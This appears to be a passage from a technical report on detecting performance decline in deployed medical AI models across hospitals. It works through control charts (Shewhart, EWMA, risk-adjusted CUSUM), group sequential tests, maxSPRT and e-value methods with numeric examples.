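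The models did well on average. The best one had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions, while two experts outlining the same tumours agree at about 0.83. But average scores were lower at several institutions, and some individual scans failed badly. In one scan, the model labelled a different disease as swelling around the tumour, and in another it missed a small second tumour. Failures occurred at institutions whether or not they had supplied training data. The top models scored similarly at any one institution, but scores varied much more between institutions, so a hospital would have learned more from its own result than from the ranking of the models.

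Setting up the evaluation took several weeks, even though the organisers had first tested it at a few sites. They solved problems through log files, emails and video calls, and communication delayed them more than computing did. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a single graphics processor. Some models did not work with certain hospitals' processors, so five institutions ran only some of them, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking. A monitoring network would face the same gaps every month. If a hospital with unusually good or bad results fails to report, the total changes even though the model has not, so the coordinator has to compare periods using only the hospitals that reported in all of them.

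The experts' outlines were also unreliable. After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share scans from 1,201 patients, and an organiser found major errors in the outlines for 125 of them (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or very rough, and in 43 cases the expert had marked blood as tumour. Excluding the faulty cases did not change the results significantly. For monitoring, the greater risk is a change in label quality, for instance when a new doctor takes over, because it would look like a change in the model.

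The organisers found these errors by looking at the scans, which a coordinator normally cannot do. When Zenk and colleagues sorted the cases by how well a strong model agreed with the expert, the fifth with the least agreement contained 54% of the major errors. Each hospital could review that fifth of its own cases and report how many labels it corrected. Explaining the model's failures was harder, because the institutions had supplied little information about their patients and scanners. A monitoring network would need to collect these details with every site summary, as far as privacy limits on small groups allow.

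## Control charts for each site and subgroup

The coordinator needs a rule for deciding when a month's count of missed patients is too high to be chance. Control charts, which factories have used since Walter Shewhart introduced them in 1924, plot a statistic over time and signal when it crosses a limit. In their 2022 paper on quality improvement for clinical AI, Feng and colleagues recommend these charts for medical models but warn that hospital data are much less uniform than factory data, which complicates several of the steps below.

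### Shewhart charts and moving averages

A Shewhart chart judges each batch of results separately. For a miss rate (1 minus sensitivity), the usual limits are

p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the reference miss rate and n is the number of positive cases in the batch. For the network's patients over 80, p₀ is 0.10 and n is 100 a month, so the upper limit is 0.19 and the chart signals at 20 misses or more. A sound model would reach 20 about once in 500 months. A model whose miss rate had risen to 0.30 would reach it in 99% of months. For such a large change this simple chart works well, although it can't signal before the month ends.

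It works less well for the network's whole caseload, where the same fault raises the miss rate only from 0.10 to 0.12. With 1,000 positive cases a month the limit is 0.128, so an average month after the decline still falls below it, and the first alarm comes after about five months. A single hospital charting all its patients would wait more than five years on average for one.

The Shewhart chart is slow because it ignores earlier batches, so five slightly bad months in a row count no more than one. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this information loss. They also note that, for a given false-alarm rate, the chart has the highest chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

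The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps some memory of earlier batches. If Y is the latest result, the chart plots

Z(new) = λY + (1 − λ)Z(old)

with limits at the target ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where σ is the standard deviation of one result. With λ = 1 this is a Shewhart chart, and a smaller λ gives more weight to the past. For the network's whole caseload, λ = 0.25 and L = 3 put the upper limit at 0.111. After the decline, the expected value of Z is 0.105 in the first month, 0.109 in the second and 0.112 in the third, which is above the limit. The average moves but the target stays fixed, so unlike a moving reference, an EWMA does not absorb a slow decline.

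Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated the average run length for each type of chart, which is the average number of results plotted before the chart signals. This is the average gap between false alarms when nothing has changed, and the average detection delay after a change. The table gives their figures for normally distributed results and includes the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, described below.

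| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA (λ = 0.25) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 500 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart takes about five times as long to signal as the EWMA and CUSUM charts. For shifts of three or more standard deviations, it is slightly faster. Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between the EWMA and the CUSUM. They suggest adding wide Shewhart limits to an EWMA when both large and small shifts matter. A lower λ is better for the smallest shifts. At the same false-alarm rate, the best value is about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation and 0.36 for a shift of two.

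### A CUSUM for missed cases

The CUSUM can update after every patient, which suits counts of rare errors. Its designer chooses two miss rates, an acceptable one and one that would call for action, and asks after each positive case which of the two makes the result more likely. Suppose the rates are 0.10 and 0.20. A miss is twice as likely under the higher rate, and a catch is 0.80/0.90 times as likely. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into scores that can be added up:

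- For a miss, add ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693.
- For a catch, add ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.
- If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.

The chart signals when the total reaches a threshold h. One miss raises the total by as much as six catches lower it. The total cannot fall below zero, because a long good period would otherwise make it so negative that the chart would be slow to signal a later decline.

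When the model is working normally, with a miss rate of 0.10, the score averages 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.118 = −0.037 per positive case, so the total stays near zero. If the miss rate rises to 0.30, the average becomes 0.30 × 0.693 − 0.70 × 0.118 = 0.125, and the total climbs. With a threshold of h = 7, the alarm sounds after about 7/0.125 = 56 positive cases, by which time the model has missed about 11 more patients than it would have at the original rate.

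The threshold also limits false alarms. The CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new running total at every case, with no floor at zero, and signaling as soon as any total reaches 7. If the model is sound, each total has a probability of at most e⁻⁷ of ever reaching 7. Lorden showed in 1971 that the average wait for a false alarm is then at least e⁷, or about 1,100 cases. *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) uses the same construction for other kinds of data, and tests with error guarantees at any stopping time depend on a similar bound.

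Raising the threshold, h, makes false alarms rarer with little added delay in detection. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the gap between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Adding 0.693 to h doubles the guaranteed gap and lengthens the delay by 5.5 cases.

There is also a limit to how fast any method can detect a change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies these charts to language models that begin to make things up, explains the limit in terms of evidence. Each case after the change supplies a fixed average amount of evidence, D, and a method that allows one false alarm in γ cases needs about ln γ in total. When false alarms have to be very rare, no method can detect the change in fewer than (ln γ)/D cases on average. The CUSUM reaches this limit if its designer guessed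 the new miss rate correctly.

A chart can take much longer to detect a decline if it was designed for a larger one. At the same threshold, a chart designed for a miss rate of 0.30 would detect that rate after 46 cases, compared with 56 for a chart designed for 0.20. But if the rate rose only to 0.20, the first chart would need about 375 cases and the second 158. It is therefore safer to design for the smallest decline that matters. Even the chart designed for 0.20 can barely detect smaller declines, because its average score becomes positive only when the miss rate exceeds 0.145.

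The coordinator can run this chart from site summaries because the scores depend only on counts. A month with 30 misses and 70 catches adds 30 × 0.693 − 70 × 0.118, or 12.5, which crosses the threshold in a single update. If sites sent weekly summaries, the total would normally cross it in the third week.

### How long the ten hospitals would wait

The network sees 100 positive cases a month, so it collects 56 in 17 days. One hospital with ten such cases a month needs 5.6 months. A chart of the whole caseload, designed to detect a rise from 0.10 to 0.12, gains only 0.0021 per case after the decline, so it needs about 3,330 cases. Collecting them takes the network 3.3 months and one hospital almost three years.

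These delays are all for a threshold of 7, which guarantees a gap of 1,100 cases between false alarms. That gap is 11 months for one chart and about five weeks for another. The comparison is fairer if every chart has the same guaranteed gap in calendar time, which the last two columns of the table set at 11 months.

| Patients on the chart | Positive cases a month | Guaranteed gap, threshold 7 | Delay, threshold 7 | Threshold for an 11-month gap | Delay at that threshold |
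|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, subgroup | 100 | 11 months | 17 days | 7.0 | 17 days |
| One site, subgroup | 10 | 110 months | 5.6 months | 4.7 | 3.7 months |
| Network, everyone | 1,000 | 1.1 months | 3.3 months | 9.3 | 4.4 months |
| One site, everyone | 100 | 11 months | 33 months | 7.0 | 33 months |

The 3.7-month delay for one hospital's subgroup is still too optimistic if all ten hospitals run such a chart. If each chart guarantees 11 months between false alarms, the guarantee across the network is only about five weeks. To restore the 11-month gap across all ten, each chart again needs a threshold of 7, which returns the delay at an average hospital to 5.6 months. Dolin and colleagues point out the same problem when a hospital charts many model inputs at once. Five subgroups at each of ten hospitals would require 50 charts, and keeping the 11-month gap across all of them would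 add about 31 cases to each chart's delay.

All these delays are approximate averages. For the subgroup chart, the standard deviation of the delay is about 22 cases, which the network sees in a week and one hospital sees in more than two months. The simple division also makes the whole-caseload delays about a tenth too long, because it ignores the floor at zero. The wait for outcomes, such as 30 days for a readmission model, must be added to every delay.

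The real average gaps between false alarms are far longer than the guaranteed ones. A closer approximation for the subgroup chart gives an average of roughly 40,000 cases, or more than 30 years for the network. The network could therefore lower the threshold to 4.7, expect a false alarm about every three years, and detect the decline in 11 days. Matching the charts on their estimated real gaps would also shorten the detection delay for the network's whole caseload from 4.4 months to about three, making that chart slightly faster than one hospital's subgroup chart instead of slightly slower. The two perform about equally well, as their equal signals of 2.1 in the earlier comparison suggested, and both are much slower than the network's subgroup chart.

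### Adjusting for each patient's risk

A chart with one fixed miss rate assumes that all patients are equally hard to diagnose. If a hospital began to receive patients at an earlier stage of the disease, the model might miss more of them even if it had not become worse. The same problem arises when hospitals compare surgeons by their patients' death rates. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) solved it in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* by giving each patient a separate pair of scores.

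Let p be the probability of a bad outcome for a particular patient at the reference level of performance, and let R be the increase in the odds that the chart should detect. The scores are

- bad outcome: ln[R/(1 − p + Rp)]
- good outcome: ln[1/(1 − p + Rp)]

With p = 0.10 and R = 2.25, these are the earlier scores of 0.693 and −0.118. A bad outcome adds less to the total when the patient was at high risk. In heart surgery with R = 2, the death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67, while a death in one high-risk group adds 0.26.

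Steiner and colleagues studied 6,994 operations at one British heart surgery centre from 1992 to 1998. They used data from the first two years, when 143 of 2,218 patients died within 30 days, to estimate each patient's risk, and charted outcomes over the following five years. Without adjustment for risk, the chart for trainee surgeons signalled unusually good results, and the chart for an experienced surgeon signalled an excess of deaths. Both signals disappeared after adjustment. The trainees had been operating on easier cases, and when an operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and was credited with the case.

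The risk-adjusted CUSUM was also faster than a running total of actual minus expected deaths. With both charts set to average 9,600 patients between false alarms, the CUSUM detected a doubling of the odds of death after 215 patients and the running total after 485. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, also found in simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM did much better than the variable life-adjusted display, a widely used chart for following surgical results case by case.

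### When the adjustment excuses the fault

Risk adjustment can hide a real decline if the variable used for adjustment is itself faulty. Steiner and colleagues left lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries out of their surgical risk score because both depend on the surgeon's judgement. If the score had included them, a surgeon who overstated them, knowingly or not, would always have appeared to do better than expected.

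With an AI model, a chart can miss a decline in performance even if nobody overstates anything. Suppose that in the reference period the model missed 30% of the patients over 80 who had no recent blood test and 5% of those who had one. One in five had no test, so the overall miss rate was 10%. The hospitals then stop ordering the test for this age group, and the model's overall miss rate rises to 30%. If the chart adjusts for whether a patient had a test, the expected miss rate also rises to 30%. The average score is then −0.075 per case, and the chart does not signal even though the model misses 20 more patients a month.

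Adjusting for age would not have had this effect. The expected miss rate for patients over 80 stays at its reference-period level, so any later rise in their actual miss rate still counts as worse performance, unless someone re-estimates the expected rates from recent data. A network should therefore adjust for patient features, such as age or disease stage, and not for anything that depends on equipment, testing habits or the model's output. It should also keep an unadjusted chart and, if only that chart signals, find out which variable accounts for the difference and why it changed.

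### A CUSUM on mammograms

*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a CUSUM on a medical AI model. The team, which included researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, used EMBED, a public collection of mammograms, to simulate an abrupt change. They charted the share of examinations that a breast cancer detector classified as negative, which requires no diagnoses. When the change was 1.5 standard deviations of the charted share, the CUSUM detected it after an average of five days, with about 293 days between false alarms. With 40 examinations a day, the team expected almost no false alarms in 60 days.

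In an earlier study, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024), the same team drew 100 examinations a day from a set of 12,800 women without cancer, for 60 days before a change and 60 days after. The change was a filter that removed noise from the images, as if a clinic had begun to process its mammograms differently, and it raised the model's specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. The chart accumulated daily deviations beyond an allowance of k standard deviations and signalled when the total reached h standard deviations. Over 1,000 runs with k = 0.5, the average delay was 3.1 days at h = 4 and 4.1 days at h = 5. The gap between false alarms was 285 days at h = 4 and 990 days at h = 5.

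The five-day detection time is not directly comparable with the months in the ten-hospital example, because the simulated change was large compared with the daily noise. A change of 1.5 standard deviations is also a larger drop in performance at a smaller site. Scaled from the earlier study's figures, it is a drop in specificity of about 4 percentage points at a site with 100 examinations a day, 6 points at a site with 40, and 12 points at a site with 10.

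The team also charted measures that use data from every examination or every healthy woman. In the earlier study, it chose specificity because the collection contained too few cancers. At the cancer detection rate in the London screening trial, 100 examinations a day would include fewer than one cancer. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.80 under those conditions, the CUSUM for missed cases with a threshold of 7 would take about 200 days to signal the drop. A chart of negative results can give an earlier warning but cannot replace a count of missed cancers.

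### Setting the limits by simulation

The earlier mammography study also shows why a hospital should not rely on textbook limits. In one simulation, a classifier's daily AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83. The chart's detection delays were within about 10% of those predicted by theory for normally distributed data, but false alarms were more frequent. With k = 0.6 and h = 5, they came every 474 days, compared with every 1,251 days for normally distributed data with the same mean and spread. With k = 1 and h = 4, they came every 1,038 days instead of every 8,197. This pattern fits the 2026 study's finding that the chart can be robust to non-normal data when it is designed for small shifts.

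For risk-adjusted charts there is no simple formula for the limits, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes for its own charts of AI outputs. A site can find its limit by simulation:

1. Choose an acceptable gap between false alarms, such as five years.
2. Draw patients at random from the reference records, with their expected miss rates.
3. Decide at random, using those rates, whether the model misses each patient.
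4. Run the chart until it signals, and repeat this several thousand times.
5. Raise or lower the limit until the average gap is the chosen one.

The site can do all of this on its own computers and send the coordinator only the limit. Steiner and colleagues calculated their limit using a table of probabilities for moving from one total to another instead of random draws. Their limit of 4.5 gave a gap of 9,600 patients, or about nine years, although the guaranteed minimum for that limit is only 90 patients. For simpler charts, the FDA's *AIM-CU* tool calculates the settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the resulting delay.

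Sites should not copy each other's control limits. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran a CUSUM on the gap in error rates between patient groups in synthetic data for 16 diseases. It detected 40 of 48 simulated shifts but also raised 27 false alarms. The misses and false alarms depended much more on the randomly generated set of patients than on the disease. Seven of the eight missed shifts were in sets that produced no false alarms, so a limit that suited one set was too strict or too loose for another. Real hospitals differ in more ways than random sets from one generator, so the problem is probably worse in practice.

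### Baselines that are only estimates

Every limit depends on the reference miss rate, which the site has to estimate. Suppose the true rate among patients over 80 has always been 13%, but the model happened to miss only ten of 100 in the reference period. An error of this size, about one standard error, is common. The chart designed for 0.10 and 0.20 would then average fewer than 2,000 cases between false alarms instead of 40,000. The network would have a false alarm every year and a half instead of every 30 years or more. Overestimating the miss rate would make the chart slow to detect a real decline in performance.

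Steiner and colleagues checked how much this mattered for their surgeons. They drew 1,000 new samples of 2,218 patients from the first two years, with repeats allowed, then re-estimated the risks and redrew the charts for each sample. At the 95th percentile of the redrawn charts, the trainees' chart never crossed the upper limit, but the experienced surgeon's crossed it briefly in 1995, which made it less certain that this surgeon was performing as expected. A hospital can do the same check with its own reference data before acting on an alarm.

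NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability*, written for measuring instruments, advises removing bad observations from the historical data and recalculating the control limits. A hospital could reasonably remove a week when its record system was down. Removing months only because their results were poor would set the reference above the model's actual past performance and cause false alarms later.

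A new site may have no history from which to set a baseline. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), which develops a CUSUM for calibration, mentions self-starting charts as an alternative to a separate baseline period. These charts estimate the baseline during monitoring, so a site can begin immediately, but an early decline can become part of the baseline, as it can with a moving reference.

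Seasons cause a related problem. Suppose the model normally misses 16% of patients over 80 in winter, when many also have respiratory infections, and fewer than 10% in summer. A chart with a fixed reference of 10% would climb every winter and might signal each time. Feng and colleagues recommend predicting each result from the known sources of variation and charting the difference. In the risk-adjusted CUSUM, this means setting p to 0.16 for winter patients. The site needs data from several past winters to estimate that figure, because a single winter with an unusual epidemic would give a misleading estimate.

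### After an alarm

A CUSUM also indicates when the trouble began. Xie and colleagues explain that the running sum of scores, without the floor at zero, is lowest at about the time of the change. On the chart, this is the last time the total was at zero. The sites can then have someone review the records of patients the model has missed since that date. Steiner and colleagues want this reviewer to have clinical knowledge but be independent of the surgeon, and a hospital could likewise require independence from the staff who run the model.

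Once the hospital has corrected the cause, it resets the total to zero, but if the correction failed, the chart would take another 56 cases to show this. Lucas and Saccucci suggest restarting partway to the limit, because a process is more likely to be off target just after an alarm. In their figures for a CUSUM and a shift of one standard deviation, starting halfway cuts the delay from 10.4 results to 6.4 and shortens the gap between false alarms only from 465 to 430. In the ten-hospital example, a restart at 3.5 would reveal a failed correction after about 28 cases, or nine days for the network. If the correction worked, the chance of a false alarm before the total returns to zero is at most 3%.

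If the review finds no cause, the hospital can reset the total but should not raise the reference to the new miss rate. A second alarm within a few weeks would then be strong evidence of a real decline, because false alarms on this chart are years apart.

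## Sequential tests that allow repeated looks

A control chart that runs long enough will raise a false alarm even if the model never changes. A network may want a stricter guarantee, such as a chance of at most 5% that a sound model ever triggers an alarm. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level doesn't provide this, because the 5% applies to a single test and a monitoring team tests again whenever new results arrive.

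### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose a coordinator tests all the results since deployment at the 5% level after each new batch. If the model is sound and the batches are equal in size, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. Five tests on separate batches would have a 23% chance. The chance is lower with accumulating results because successive tests share most of their data, but it keeps rising with each look. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain, because a running total eventually goes beyond 1.96 standard errors, or any other fixed multiple, by chance alone.

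Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a team checking calibration every day at the 5% level will almost certainly have a false alarm within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes-or-no results whose true average was 0.6. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence limit for the average, which should be too high 10% of the time. This held when they calculated the limit once, but when they recalculated it as results arrived, the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once soon passed 10%. Dividing the permitted 10% among the looks kept the error rate within 10%, but gave less precise limits than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

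### A few planned looks

Clinical trials have the same problem, because a committee checks the results several times before the trial ends. A group sequential design sets a stricter limit at each look than a single test would use, so that the chance of a false alarm across all looks is 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same limit every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a limit that is very strict at first and close to the single-test limit at the end.

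The table gives both limits for five equally spaced looks. The last column shows the expected signal from the invented network's whole caseload if sensitivity is 0.88 instead of 0.90 all year. All figures are in standard errors.

| Look | Months of data | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Expected signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 5.7 |
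| 4 | 9.6 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 7.3 |

The network would usually detect this decline at the first look with the Pocock limit, but not until the second with the O'Brien–Fleming limit. Trials often use the O'Brien–Fleming limit because stopping early on weak evidence wastes the trial. When a model may be missing sick patients, waiting does more harm, which favours the Pocock limit.

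Both designs assume that the looks take place on schedule. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, removes this requirement. The team chooses in advance a function α(t), the total chance of a false alarm that it may use up by the time a share t of the planned data has arrived. At each look, it sets the limit so that the chance of a first false alarm at that look equals the increase in α(t) since the last one. Two common functions for a total of 5% are

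- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)
- Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halfway through the data, the O'Brien–Fleming type has spent 0.6% and the Pocock type 3.1%. The team can add or move looks, provided that it does not do so because of the results.

By the end of the planned data, the team has used its whole 5% allowance for false alarms, but the hospital is still using the model. The team could start a new test each year, in which case a sound model would trigger one false alarm every 20 years on average. But a decline that began in November would barely affect that year's total, and the team would start over in January without that evidence. These designs also need a written plan, and Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after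 deployment.

### Wald's test and the version for vaccine safety

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), from the 1940s, allows a look after every case. It compares two miss rates, such as 0.10 and 0.20, by calculating the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are under the higher rate. Testing continues while this ratio lies between two limits:

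β/(1 − α) < likelihood ratio < (1 − β)/α

α is the chance of a false alarm, and β is the chance of missing a real rise to the higher rate. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, the limits are 0.21 and 16. Each miss multiplies the ratio by 2, and each catch by 8/9. The logarithms of these factors are the CUSUM scores of 0.693 and −0.118 from the previous section. If the miss rate among patients over 80 is 0.30 from the start, the ratio reaches the upper limit after about 22 positive cases. If the rate is 0.10, the ratio reaches the lower limit after about 42 positive cases, and the test ends with the conclusion that the model is sound.

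That makes the SPRT suitable for a question with a definite end, such as whether a repaired model works again. It is less suitable for open-ended monitoring, because a model that passes in March may decline in April. The designer must also specify the higher miss rate in advance.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised SPRT (maxSPRT) for vaccine safety, where nobody knows beforehand how much a vaccine might raise the risk of a side effect. At each look, the test uses whichever increased rate fits the data best. For counts of rare events, with c observed and μ expected, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

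LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ) if c is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise

Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data makes large values more common, so the limit has to be higher. The limit also depends on how long monitoring will last. For the network's patients over 80, 120 misses would be expected in a year, and a limit of about 4 keeps the chance of a false alarm within that year to 5%.

If the miss rate is 0.30 from the first day, the LLR reaches 4 after about nine days, when the model has missed nine patients and about three misses were expected. If the rate rises to 0.30 only after six normal months, the LLR reaches 4 five and a half weeks after the rise, because the 60 misses expected in those six months dilute the excess. The formula slightly overstates chance variation here because misses are not rare at rates of 0.10 or 0.30, but the dilution would also occur with an exact formula.

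### E-values and the 1/α threshold

Tests based on e-values need no schedule of looks and no end date. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. It can be understood as the money held by a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets, on each positive case, that the model will miss it. A miss multiplies the money by 2 and a catch multiplies it by 8/9, as in the SPRT. At a miss rate of 0.10, the average factor is 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1, so the bettor breaks even on average. At a lower rate, the bettor loses on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that the miss rate is above 0.10.

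Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a test. Let α be the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and suppose the miss rate is at most 0.10.

1. The bettor resolves to stop as soon as the money reaches 1/α.
2. Stopping cannot make a fair or unfavourable game profitable, so the expected amount after n cases is still at most 1.
3. If the money has reached 1/α by case n, the bettor holds at least that much. The expected amount is therefore at least (1/α) × P(alarm by case n).
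4. Together these give P(alarm by case n) ≤ α. This is true for every n, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is also at most α.

For α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20. The team can check the results after every case, skip a month or stop early, and the guarantee still holds. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that Wald's test without its lower limit is a test of this kind.

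The coordinator can calculate the amount from site summaries, because it depends only on the numbers of misses and catches. A month with 30 misses and 70 catches multiplies the amount by about 280,000. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the average number of cases to an alarm as ln(1/α) divided by the average evidence per case. For α = 0.01 and 0.05 units of evidence per case, this is about 92 cases. For the network's patients over 80, with α = 0.05 and a miss rate of 0.30 from the start, it is 3.0/0.125, or 24 cases. If the model fails in a way that the bet was not designed to detect, the evidence may stop growing.

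The bet does not have to stay the same. The general formula, as Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) give it in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, is

M = product over all cases of [1 + λ(z − ε)]

where z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, ε is the highest acceptable miss rate, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/ε. The factors 2 and 8/9 come from ε = 0.10 and λ = 1.11. The team may change λ for each case according to earlier results, as long as it does so before seeing the outcome. It therefore does not have to guess the new miss rate in advance.

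A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimation. It gives an interval after each case, and the chance that all the intervals contain the true value is at least, say, 95%. One way to construct it is to bet separately against every possible miss rate and keep the rates for which the money has not reached 20 times the starting stake. The intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals because they must remain valid however many times someone looks.

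Brannath and Fischer also show that flexible trial designs and tests based on e-values are mathematically equivalent, but that people use them for different purposes. Trial designers usually use the whole 5% to maximize the chance of detecting an effect within the planned trial. A test based on e-values often leaves some of it unused, so a team whose e-value is 8 at the end of the year can continue testing. For a model with no planned end date, this flexibility is worth somewhat slower detection.

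### Testing the error rate since deployment

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply confidence sequences to deployed models. Their test ignores harmless changes and signals only if the model's average error since deployment, the running risk, exceeds the original error by more than a tolerance:

alarm if L > U + tolerance

U is an upper limit on the original error, which the team calculates once from reference data. L is a lower limit on the running risk, which the team recalculates as outcomes arrive. If U has a 2.5% chance of being too low and L has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The error measure must be bounded, as a miss rate is, and the cases must be independent. The method allows the error rate to change from case to case if the team uses a suitable type of lower limit.

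One experiment used distorted images of handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only one distortion, which moved the digit within the image and looked the mildest to a human eye, consistently harmed the classifier. Another experiment used small photographs with three levels of added fog, and only the thickest fog consistently caused harm. The test therefore helps separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, which input monitoring cannot do.

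Its weakness is that the running risk averages over every month since deployment, so earlier good months delay detection of a rise in errors. Suppose the miss rate among the network's patients over 80 is 0.10 for twelve months and then rises to 0.30. After one bad month, the average is (12 × 0.10 + 0.30)/13, or 0.115. With a tolerance of 0.05, the average has to exceed 0.15, which takes more than four months even if the team knows both error rates exactly. By then the model has missed 80 additional patients. If the rise came after three good years, detection would take more than a year.

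More data from each month would not help, because the test checks whether average performance since deployment is acceptable, and after one bad month the average still is. That might be useful to a regulator reviewing a product's record, but a hospital needs to know whether the model works now.

### Joining few outcomes with many predictions

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* deals with a different cause of delay, the shortage of confirmed outcomes. A second model guesses the missing outcomes, and the few confirmed ones correct its bias. In the simplest version, the estimate is

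error = guessed error among unconfirmed cases + (true error − guessed error among confirmed cases)

Suppose the second model's guesses imply an error rate of 8% among 1,500 unconfirmed cases and 7% among 100 confirmed cases, where the true rate is 10%. The guesses are 3 percentage points too low on the confirmed cases, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3%, or 11%. A poor second model makes this estimate less precise, though still right on average. The method therefore multiplies both guessed rates, 8% and 7%, by a weight that it sets from earlier data and lowers when the guesses have been uninformative.

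The experiments used one confirmed and 15 unconfirmed cases per step and allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the first, noise gradually degraded the images a classifier had to sort. In the second, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200.

| Experiment | True running risk passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with confirmed cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
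| Images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The additional predictions shortened the delay by about 20% for images and 12% for the language model. A method that used no confirmed outcomes raised no alarm during the image experiment. Better predictions led to earlier alarms on the language task, at step 450 on average with the strongest of five labelling models and step 509 with the weakest.

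These gains are useful but modest. The method still tests the running risk, so a long period of good performance would delay detection, as before. It also assumes that the confirmed cases are a random sample, so verification bias would distort the correction unless the hospital confirmed outcomes for some randomly chosen patients.

### Testing the current error rate

Timans and colleagues test whether the error rate is above the limit now, instead of on average since deployment. They use the betting formula above and raise an alarm when the money reaches 1/α. The current error rate is the right thing to test, but a good period still delays the alarm. If the network bet the same share of its money on every case, twelve good months would leave it with almost nothing. After the miss rate rose to 0.30, it would need about 375 positive cases, or nearly four months, to reach 20, compared with 24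 cases for a new bettor.

Their method reduces the problem by betting nothing while the recent error rate is below the limit. It can also base the bet only on a window of recent cases. A shorter window reacts faster but makes the bets more erratic. Even so, their theoretical upper bound on the delay grows with the length of the good period.

In one test, an image classifier had to recognise pictures unlike those in its training data, and the share of such pictures rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The acceptable error rate and the permitted chance of a false alarm were both 10%. Over 50 runs, an uncorrected running average often raised false alarms, while the betting methods stayed within the false-alarm limit but took longer to raise an alarm. In a second test, a classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images was used on images from the following five years. The multiplying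 bet had the shortest delays of the methods with a guarantee.

The team ran a separate bet for each possible decision threshold of the classifier, which produced a list of the thresholds that still met the limit. A hospital could use such a list when it resets a model's threshold, as the London screening team did. But the guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so the hospital would have to check its choice on new patients.

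### Restarting the evidence

The full remedy is to start a new bettor at every case. When the model declines, one bettor has just begun and has lost nothing during the good period. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop this approach. If L is the factor for the latest case (2 for a miss and 8/9 for a catch), two simple versions are

- Shiryaev–Roberts: M(new) = L × (M(old) + 1)
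- CUSUM: M(new) = L × max(M(old), 1)

Both versions start at 0. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up the money held by all the bettors, who each start with one dollar, while the CUSUM version counts only the richest bettor's money. After a catch followed by two misses, M is 9.6 in the first version and 4 in the second. The CUSUM version is the chart from the previous section before taking logarithms, so that chart's threshold of 7 corresponds to about 1,100 here.

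The guarantee follows from the same argument as Ville's inequality. When the model is sound, the bettors make no profit on average, so their expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of dollars they have brought, which equals the average number of cases up to that time. The total is at least b at an alarm, so the average number of cases before a false alarm is also at least b. With b = 1,100, the network would detect the rise to 0.30 in the same 17 days as the CUSUM chart, whether the good period before it lasted one year or ten.

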